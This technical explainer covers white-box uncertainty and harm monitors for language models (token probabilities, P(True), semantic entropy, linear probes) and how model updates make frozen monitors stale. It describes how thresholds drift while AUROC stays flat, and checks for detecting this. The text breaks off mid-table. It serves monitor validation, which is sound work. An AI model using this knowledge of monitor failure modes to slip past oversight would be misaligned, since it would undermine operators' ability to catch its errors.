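# How post-training changes the signals that uncertainty monitors read

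## What uncertainty monitors read and what post-training changes

A large language model writes its answers one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty monitor scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that an operator can hold the answer back, check it against a source or pass it to a person. White-box monitors compute that score using the model's output probabilities, hidden states or weights, not only its text.

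Those quantities belong to a particular set of weights, and developers change the weights often. A base model has been pretrained on a large body of text but has had no other training. Post-training is all the training that follows. An update is any change to the monitored model: a new release, further training, or compression to fewer bits. A monitor goes stale when an update means it no longer performs as validated. How easily that happens depends on where in the model the monitor reads and what the update changes.

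### From a question to an answer

When a model reads the question "What is the capital of France?", it turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector using the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

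To choose the next token, the model takes the last token's hidden state h at the final layer and multiplies it by an output matrix W. This gives a raw score, the logit, for every token v in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

z = Wh, then p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to p. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always picks it and sampling picks it 90% of the time. The logits can be divided by a temperature before the softmax, and a high temperature flattens the distribution while a low one sharpens it. The model then appends the chosen token and repeats the computation until the answer ends.

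A monitor can read the model's hidden states, its output probabilities, or several sampled answers. Training can change one of these signals without changing the others. For example, if an update rotated every final hidden state and counter-rotated W to match, the probabilities, and therefore the answers, would stay the same, but a detector that relies on a fixed direction in the hidden states would now be using the wrong direction. Real training doesn't produce such an exact rotation, but the example shows why a monitor that reads hidden states can fail even when the outputs haven't changed.

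### Output probabilities

The simplest signal is the highest token probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the probability of a classifier's predicted class to separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. It also warned that the number misleads as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. For an answer of n tokens, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, average it over the answer:

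highest probability = (1/n) Σₜ maxᵥ pₜ(v)

Entropy takes in the whole distribution at each step:

entropy = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Unlike the highest token probability, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens. If the top token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy of that step is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If a thousand other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is about 4.1, but the highest probability is still 0.5.

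The third common signal is the log-probability of the answer that the model actually gave, divided by its length. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, write it as

ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer. Their uncertainty score is 1 − exp(ℓ), and perplexity, another name that turns up often, is exp(−ℓ). Without the division, long answers look bad merely for being long: ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, a single token at 0.9 has 0.9. The correction assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this holds only sometimes, and that the practice has little theoretical backing despite its empirical success.

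### Three ways to score a monitor

Three metrics are often used to test whether such a number makes a good alarm. Here are four invented answers, with the model's confidence in each before and after a hypothetical update that raises every confidence without changing the answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence before | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | correct | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| B | wrong | 0.85 | 0.97 |
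| C | correct | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| D | wrong | 0.55 | 0.91 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. Here the alarm score is 1 minus confidence. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four wrong–correct pairs; the exception is that B has a lower alarm score than C. AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is still 0.75 after the update.

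Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. With A and B in one group and C and D in the other, the gaps before the update are 0.4 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.25. After the update, it is 0.45. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while Srey and colleagues use ten groups covering equal ranges of confidence, so comparing ECEs across papers requires caution.

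The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score penalises both bad ranking and bad calibration. Here it rises from 0.29 to 0.44, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. An alarm set to go off below a confidence of 0.60 previously flagged D and now flags nothing, even though AUROC has not changed.

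### Self-evaluation and repeated sampling

Instead of reading the probabilities of the answer itself, a monitor can feed the answer back. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and took the probability of "(A)" as P(True). Where the prompt asks for yes or no, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) rescales the result so that the two options sum to one:

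P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The method needs no training set, but its results depend on what else is in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, with a smaller effect on AUROC. Post-trained models also receive prompts inside a chat template, which can itself shift confidence.

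Token probabilities have a further weakness, which P(True) partly avoids. A model may hesitate between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", and the hesitation lowers the probability of either sentence without any doubt about the fact. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, removes this by working on meanings. The monitor samples several answers to the same question and uses a small language model to test whether each pair of answers entails each other in both directions. It then merges those that do into clusters c, adds up the probabilities inside each cluster and computes

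semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In their example, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two answers gives clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers per question, which takes much more computation than clustering them. They also acknowledge that the method can miss common misconceptions, because a model that has learned one gives the same wrong answer every time and so has low semantic entropy.

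Farquhar and colleagues tested uncertainty measures on 30 combinations of model and task, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states. I would not assume this ranking holds for current models. Srey and colleagues tested newer models on claims taken from long open-ended answers and found that no class of method consistently performed best.

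### Linear probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property from hidden states. For an uncertainty monitor the property is whether the answer is correct. The recipe that Srey and colleagues follow is close to standard:

1. Run the model on about a thousand questions and keep its answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, by comparison with a reference or, for free-form answers, with a second language model as judge.
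3. Save one vector f per answer, for instance the hidden state of the last generated token at the last layer.
4. Rescale each coordinate of f to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training answers.
5. Fit a weight vector w and a bias b so that P(correct) = σ(w·f + b) matches the labels, where σ is the logistic function, and test on answers held back from training.

Fewer labels are often enough. In experiments on Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, AUROC reached a useful level with around 128 to 256 labelled examples, and more examples improved it only modestly for the last hidden state. More complex classifiers added little to strong hidden-state features and generally did worse when the questions came from a different dataset.

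Designers of monitors must also choose which layer to read. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression at every layer and keeps the one with the best AUROC on a development set. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method that requires no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as a "truthfulness direction". This direction separates true statements from false ones in the input, which is related to, but different from, detecting the model's own errors.

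Because probes are trained with supervision, they take little compute to run but are easy to mistrain. Farquhar and colleagues found that their hidden-state classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, even though the model was unchanged. Updating the model can also cause errors, because a frozen probe, one trained before the update and applied unchanged after it, keeps its weights, bias, layer number, and the means and standard deviations from step 4, all of which describe the old model. A refit probe, trained afresh on the updated model, shows what can still be read from that model.

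| Signal | Extra work per answer | Labels needed to build it | What it carries over from the old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability, entropy, log-probability | almost none | none | threshold |
| P(True) | one further pass through the model | none, or a few examples in the prompt | threshold and prompt |
| Semantic entropy | five to ten sampled answers, plus clustering | none | threshold and sampling settings |
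| Linear probe | one dot product | roughly a hundred or more | threshold, layer, rescaling and weights |

Even the signals that need no labels to build need some labelled answers before anyone can choose a threshold or measure an AUROC.

### What each kind of update moves

**Supervised instruction tuning** trains the base model on prompts paired with good responses. *RLSR* (2025) gives the loss as −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the target response, given the prompt x and the earlier tokens. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the loss has no term that penalizes moving away from the base model.

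**Preference training** starts from judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r to those judgements and then train the language model to maximise, in the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, added this penalty to stop the model from over-optimising an imperfect reward. In RLHF, the penalty therefore limits changes to output probabilities on text that the model itself generates. The objective does not include hidden states, and the reference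 is already a post-trained model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response y⁺ relative to the rejected one y⁻, each measured against the frozen reference:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

In *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, the trained model and the reference start from the same checkpoint. The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so both probabilities can fall together. Like RLHF, DPO can alter every weight.

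**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *PaperGym* (2026) notes that every token in an answer gets the same credit. Training can change all the weights, and developers sometimes leave out the penalty that would keep the model's probabilities close to their starting values.

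**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student may learn from text that the teacher wrote, or it may write its own answers while the teacher supplies a target for each token. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* that the second method gives dense guidance but ignores whether the answer is correct. Distillation changes the student's weights to bring its behaviour closer to the teacher's, and does not try to preserve the student's earlier state. If the student replaces the teacher in a product, its hidden states may have a different length from the teacher's, in which case a probe trained on the teacher will not fit.

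**Low-rank adapters (LoRA)** freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The low rank limits the form of the change but not its magnitude. Because each layer feeds the next, an adapter in one layer also shifts the hidden states in all later layers.

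**Quantization** stores the weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which slightly changes the values in nearly all the large matrices. It usually involves no further training. Plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest value available, while methods such as GPTQ choose the rounding that keeps each layer's outputs on sample text close to the originals. Unlike the training losses above, that objective refers to the model's internal activations.

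A single release can combine several of these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family whose Think version went through supervised tuning on reasoning traces from stronger models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints after each stage, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Supervised tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think version and 38% in the Instruct version, which had broader training data. DPO removed another 4% of the base model's diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct. Checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average.

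This matters most for semantic entropy, which needs sampled answers to disagree. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final models' 16 samples amounted to about 1.3 distinct answers. Some of that loss is welcome, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. But on an instruction-following benchmark, 83% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so fewer errors don't explain much of the narrowing there. They measured diversity and did not test a monitor. Semantic entropy could fall on every question and still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

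## Testing a monitor before and after an update

An operator can test whether an update has made an uncertainty monitor stale by running the same questions through the old and new models and scoring both sets of answers with the frozen monitor, using a refit probe as the benchmark. Release notes are unlikely to provide this information. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.

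### Running the comparison

For a probe, the comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect questions like the ones users ask, and reserve some of them for training the refit probe.
2. Generate answers with both models, using the same decoding settings and, if the new model allows it, the same prompt format.
3. Grade both sets of answers.
4. Score both sets with the frozen probe at its old threshold.
5. Train the refit probe on the new model's answers to the reserved questions, and use it to score the new model's other answers.

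Suppose the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the old model and 0.70 on the new one. If the refit probe reaches 0.84, the new hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones, but the frozen probe no longer fits them well. If the refit probe reaches only 0.71, retraining the probe won't help much and the operator probably needs a different signal.

The fairest comparison is between the two probes on the new model, because both are scored on the same answers. The old model's AUROC comes from a different set of mistakes. A better model makes fewer easy mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect, so AUROC can fall even when the probe works well on the new model. For entropy and the other output-probability signals, the operator can refit only the threshold.

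It also helps to repeat the run on the old model with another sampling seed or on other hardware, to see how much the figures vary without an update.

AUROC covers only one of four things that can fail:

| What can fail | What goes wrong | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Wrong answers no longer tend to score above correct ones | AUROC of the frozen and the refit probe |
| Probability scale | A score that meant a 50% risk of error now means some other risk | ECE and Brier score |
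| Operating point | The old threshold flags a different share of correct or wrong answers | False-alarm rate and detection rate at the old threshold |
| Labels | The stored grades describe the old model's answers | Share of grades that change when the new answers are graded |

ECE should be used alongside another metric here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a predictor can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy. Such a monitor is well calibrated but can't flag which answers are more likely to be wrong.

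### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's alarm scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores for wrong answers follow N(2,1). The gap between a random wrong answer's score and a random correct one's then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 − Φ(2.33) = 1% of correct answers and 1 − Φ(2.33 − 2) = 37% of wrong ones. Now let an update raise every score by 0.8, or lower every score by 0.8.

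| | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Every score up by 0.8 | 0.92 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Every score down by 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.09% | 13% |

AUROC doesn't change, since the order of the scores is the same, but the operator would notice a large difference in the alarms. In 10,000 answers of which 1,000 are wrong, the monitor originally raises about 90 false alarms and catches 370 errors. After the upward shift it raises about 570 false alarms and catches 680 errors. After the downward shift it raises 8 false alarms and catches 130 errors. The people who review the alarms will probably report the upward shift, because the extra work annoys them. The downward shift shortens their queue, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the new model is better.

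The probability scale breaks as well. With one answer in ten wrong, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of an error at score s as

2s − 2 − ln 9

so a score of 2.1 means a 50% chance that the answer is wrong. After the upward shift, the same score means 17%.

Probabilities can also become wrong when the score distributions for correct and wrong answers do not change. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a score of 2.1 means a 32% chance of error instead of 50%, because wrong answers have become rarer at every score. The false-alarm and detection rates stay the same, since the first is calculated only from correct answers and the second only from wrong ones. Scores therefore need to be converted to probabilities in a new way even after an update that only improves accuracy.

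The monitor ranks answers less accurately only if the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap more than before. If the mean score of wrong answers falls from 2 to 1 while that of correct answers stays at 0, AUROC drops to 0.76. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor then detects 9% of errors, and no threshold restores both the old detection rate and the old false-alarm rate.

### Why error labels expire

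The test labels for an uncertainty monitor record whether a particular model's answers are wrong, so a team has to regrade any answers that change after an update. For a harm monitor, the team can label its test requests once and reuse them after every update, because a request for instructions to build a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often this happens between successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, updating from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. But the new model got wrong 277 of the 951 questions that the old one had answered correctly. The accuracy figures imply that about 259 other questions changed from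 wrong to right, so about 18% of the 3,000 results changed. The same calculation for their four other same-family updates gives 17% to 29%.

Some of these changes probably come from guessing, since the models answered without reasoning first and got fewer than half of the questions right. On easier questions, grades from before an update are more likely to remain correct afterward. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, only 2.6% of the correct answers on GSM8K turned wrong. At the other extreme, 55% of the correct answers on a harder mathematics benchmark turned wrong between two Mistral releases, although overall accuracy rose slightly.

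Researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip, and they calculate the flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early work on the problem in image classifiers, divides the number of flips by the total number of examples. Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of examples that the old model got right. The Llama update has a flip rate of 9% by the first definition and 29% by the second. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60% for some language-model updates and tasks, with more flips when the performance gain is small. A release can therefore make many grades obsolete even if its benchmark score barely changes.

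Outdated grades can lead an operator to conclude that a working monitor no longer works well. Suppose the update leaves the scores that the monitor in the worked example gives to correct and wrong answers unchanged, and the flips are unrelated to those scores. Grading the new answers with the old Llama labels then gives an AUROC of 0.75, although the true value is 0.92, and a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, although the true rate is 1%. The measured false-alarm rate is too high because 29% of the answers marked as correct are now wrong, and the monitor rightly flags many of them.

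Regrading only the answers that looked doubtful is unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, ranking the old model's correct answers from least to most confident predicted which ones would flip fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same ranking gave 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to chance. A safer way to save work is to keep the grade wherever the final answer is identical, which works for multiple-choice options and numbers, and regrade the rest.

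Free-form answers need a judge to label them. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, a judge model receives the question, acceptable reference answers and any known wrong answers, and labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark leaves abstentions out of its main metrics. Leaving them out is reasonable for ranking detectors on one model, but an update can change how often a model declines to answer, so the metrics before and after it would cover different questions. An operator should report the abstention rate alongside the metrics, or compare only the questions that both models answered.

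### Labels that belong to a text

An error label that marks a false statement in a particular passage stays correct after any update, and a probe can learn from that passage whichever model wrote it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes from five models on one another's text. Their AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on text from their own model.

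Labels on old passages are less useful for catching a model's own errors. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions whose answers the model knows, and found that different models hallucinate on different questions. A probe trained on data not specific to a model did worse at detecting that model's hallucinations. Old labelled passages can therefore supplement graded answers from the new model, but not replace them.

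Another option is to keep a separate, unchanging model to read the answers, and to probe that model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) studies this design. Updating the model that writes the answers doesn't alter how the reader processes a given text, although the probe still depends on one reader, one layer and one numeric precision. An update can still make the threshold less suitable. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.763 on the whole test set but about 0.40 on two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. Rarer errors lower precision, and so F1, even when the probe detects them equally well, and errors become rarer when an update makes a model more accurate. An old reader may also become less effective as the answering model improves. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which used models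 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, smaller readers generally did worse on the answers of stronger models.

### Frozen harm probes across public updates

Harm monitors make it easier to isolate an update's effect on a frozen probe, because the update doesn't change which requests are harmful. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using hidden states averaged over the prompt's tokens. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests on the old model, then replaced the model and changed nothing else.

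The test covered 16 updates between public models. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, which makes 18 cells, each being one update on one dataset. A cell counts as failing closed if the false-alarm rate at least doubles, and as failing open if it falls to half or less. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed in between. Eight of the 18 are shown here.

| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
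| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base → Instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base → Instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base → supervised tuning | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, both Instruct | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
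| Qwen2.5 7B, base → Instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO → final Instruct | 1.06 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless requests.) That cell also had the largest change in AUROC of all 18, only 0.0058. None of the 18 cells met either of the criteria that Shire and Kim took from an earlier benchmark, which calls a probe stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

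These results show the two shifts from the worked example in real models. In all ten cells that failed closed, the detection rate rose along with the false alarms. The Mistral Instruct update had the opposite effect, halving the detection rate while AUROC fell by 0.004.

The new models still contained the information, since refitting the probe changed AUROC by a median of 0.002 across 16 comparisons, most of them on the same updates. The problem also wasn't limited to linear probes. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network instead, it failed closed in seven of the nine cells they tried. Hardware did not explain the problem either, because moving one unchanged model to a different type of GPU changed the false-alarm rate by less than 1%.

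An average over ordinary requests can hide a monitor's errors on borderline ones. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen probe's false-alarm rate rose by only 17% on the main test set. On XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before. A similar test for an uncertainty monitor would use a separate set of questions that the model usually answers correctly but with some uncertainty.

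A 1% threshold is hard to estimate precisely. Among 1,000 harmless requests, it sits near the tenth-highest score, so a different thousand would give a different threshold. Shire and Kim therefore also tested whether the new model missed the 1% target by more than the old model did from one split to the next. Of seven updates tested with the same dataset, only the two with the largest rises, Mistral and Gemma 2, exceeded that variation. With a 5% target, where the threshold is steadier, six of the seven did. Shire and Kim do not know why the two ways of judging damage give different results at 5%, and they chose the factor-of-two cuts after seeing the first scores. I therefore give less weight to the exact number of failures than to the size of the largest ones.

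### How far the harm results carry

Nine of the ten cells that started from a base model failed closed. Of the eight that started from an already post-trained model, one failed closed and one failed open. The step from a base model to a post-trained one may cause most of the failures, but Shire and Kim's design can't establish this because the input format changed along with the kind of update. In their first phase, which includes nine of the ten base-model cells, both models read the bare prompt. In the second, post-trained models read prompts inside their chat templates.

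The effect of an update also depends on which token position the probe reads. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the formatted prompt, three cells failed open and none failed closed. For the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the false-alarm rate rose to 2.3 times its old value with the averaged hidden state but fell to about half with the last token, at the same layer and with the same regularisation. Many uncertainty probes also read a single token, so an update won't necessarily raise their scores, even though it raised scores in most of these cells.

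All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, and some of the updates changed the models' configuration as well as their weights. The probes detected harmful requests rather than uncertainty, but Shire and Kim cite concurrent work that found a similar pattern in probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, where post-training mostly shifted the scores and left the ranking intact. I think the harm results are good evidence that an uncertainty monitor's threshold can fail while its AUROC stays stable, but weak evidence about how badly it will fail.

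### Why similar hidden states are no reassurance

An operator without labels might compare the two models' hidden states directly. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the old and new hidden states, with one row per prompt, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of states match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale.

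In the update between the Llama 3 and 3.1 base models, the frozen probe's false-alarm rate tripled even though CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer. In the Mistral update with the fifteen-fold rise, the lowest CKA was 0.918. Part of the reason is that CKA subtracts the column means, which removes any shift that all prompts share. If an update added the same vector d to every hidden state, CKA would stay at exactly 1, but every probe score would move by w·d, where w is the probe's weights in the units of the hidden state. Rotations also leave CKA unchanged, but they can ruin a frozen probe's ranking.

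### Estimating the new false-alarm rate

If an update mostly shifts and stretches the scores, their mean and standard deviation should be enough to explain the new false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tested this with what they call a two-moment model. It takes each harmless prompt's old score f(x) and moves it to

f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same figures after it. Counting how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold gives a modelled change in the false-alarm rate, which can be set beside the real one.

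In the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any evaluation scores. The model predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, which here include several layers per update. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the false-alarm rate had hardly moved in most of those cells. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17. A version that used only the shift in the mean was close in 9, so the spread of the scores matters as well. In the worked example, widening the scores of correct answers from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3, with the same mean, would raise false alarms from 1% to 3.7%.

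The two-moment model uses the new scores of the very prompts whose false alarms it accounts for. It explains the damage after the fact and can't forecast it. For practical use, Shire and Kim propose an estimated-rate check, which takes the means and standard deviations from a stored set of harmless prompts and treats the scores as normally distributed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

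T is the old threshold, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is 6.4 for the upward shift and 0.09 for the downward shift, so the check would raise an alarm for both.

Shire and Kim scored the check on separate harmless prompts, across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means the real false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

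| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update. It catches slightly more of the damage but also flags nearly half of the harmless updates, since scores can change without crossing the threshold. The estimated-rate check did poorly on Qwen2.5, where it found only about a third of the few damaged layers.

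With a large stored set of prompts, the formula has little advantage over counting false alarms. With 200 prompts and a 1% threshold, only two false alarms are expected, and the formula's estimate separated damaged from undamaged cells better than the count did. If the false-alarm rate has changed, the same prompts can be used to reset the threshold.

For a harm monitor, this check needs no new labels. For an uncertainty monitor, correct answers take the place of harmless prompts, and the operator has to grade the new model's answers to identify them. Without grading, the operator couldn't separate a change in the monitor's scores from a change in the model's error rate. A model that is right 70% of the time has to answer about 1,430 questions to supply 1,000 correct answers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms among those 1,000 is ten, with a standard deviation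 of about three. That is enough to notice a fivefold rise but not to measure a small one. Correct answers test only for false alarms, so the operator also needs the graded wrong answers to find out whether the monitor still detects errors.

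## Output probabilities after instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning and preference training usually raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. OpenAI published early evidence of this in its 2023 GPT-4 report, which plotted accuracy against confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The pretrained model's points lay near the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and the post-trained model's points lay farther from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that recent releases generally lack calibration results, and they name the GPT-4 report as an exception. The newer figures here come from researchers testing open models.

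### How far confidence rises

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option. Each instruct model answered twice, once from the same plain prompt as the base model and once inside its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Comparing the two models on the plain prompt shows the effect of training, and comparing the instruct model's two runs shows the effect of the template.

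| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template | Accuracy, base → instruct with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% → 74% |

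On average, the training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template raised it by another 0.027. The template accounts for about half of the rise in Llama 3.1 8B but almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. An operator who changes only the template should therefore re-check the threshold.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found much larger rises in ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For Gemma 3 12B, ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while accuracy fell from 42% to 40%. Across their seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the base models had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07 and the instruct models 0.33 to 0.66.

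### Why the studies report different sizes

The way of extracting confidence probably explains little of this gap. Hu and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness, a common test program that compares the model's probabilities for the listed options, so both groups read much the same signal. The difficulty of the questions explains more. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy recovers the mean confidence. Two models appear in both studies:

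| Instruct model | Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
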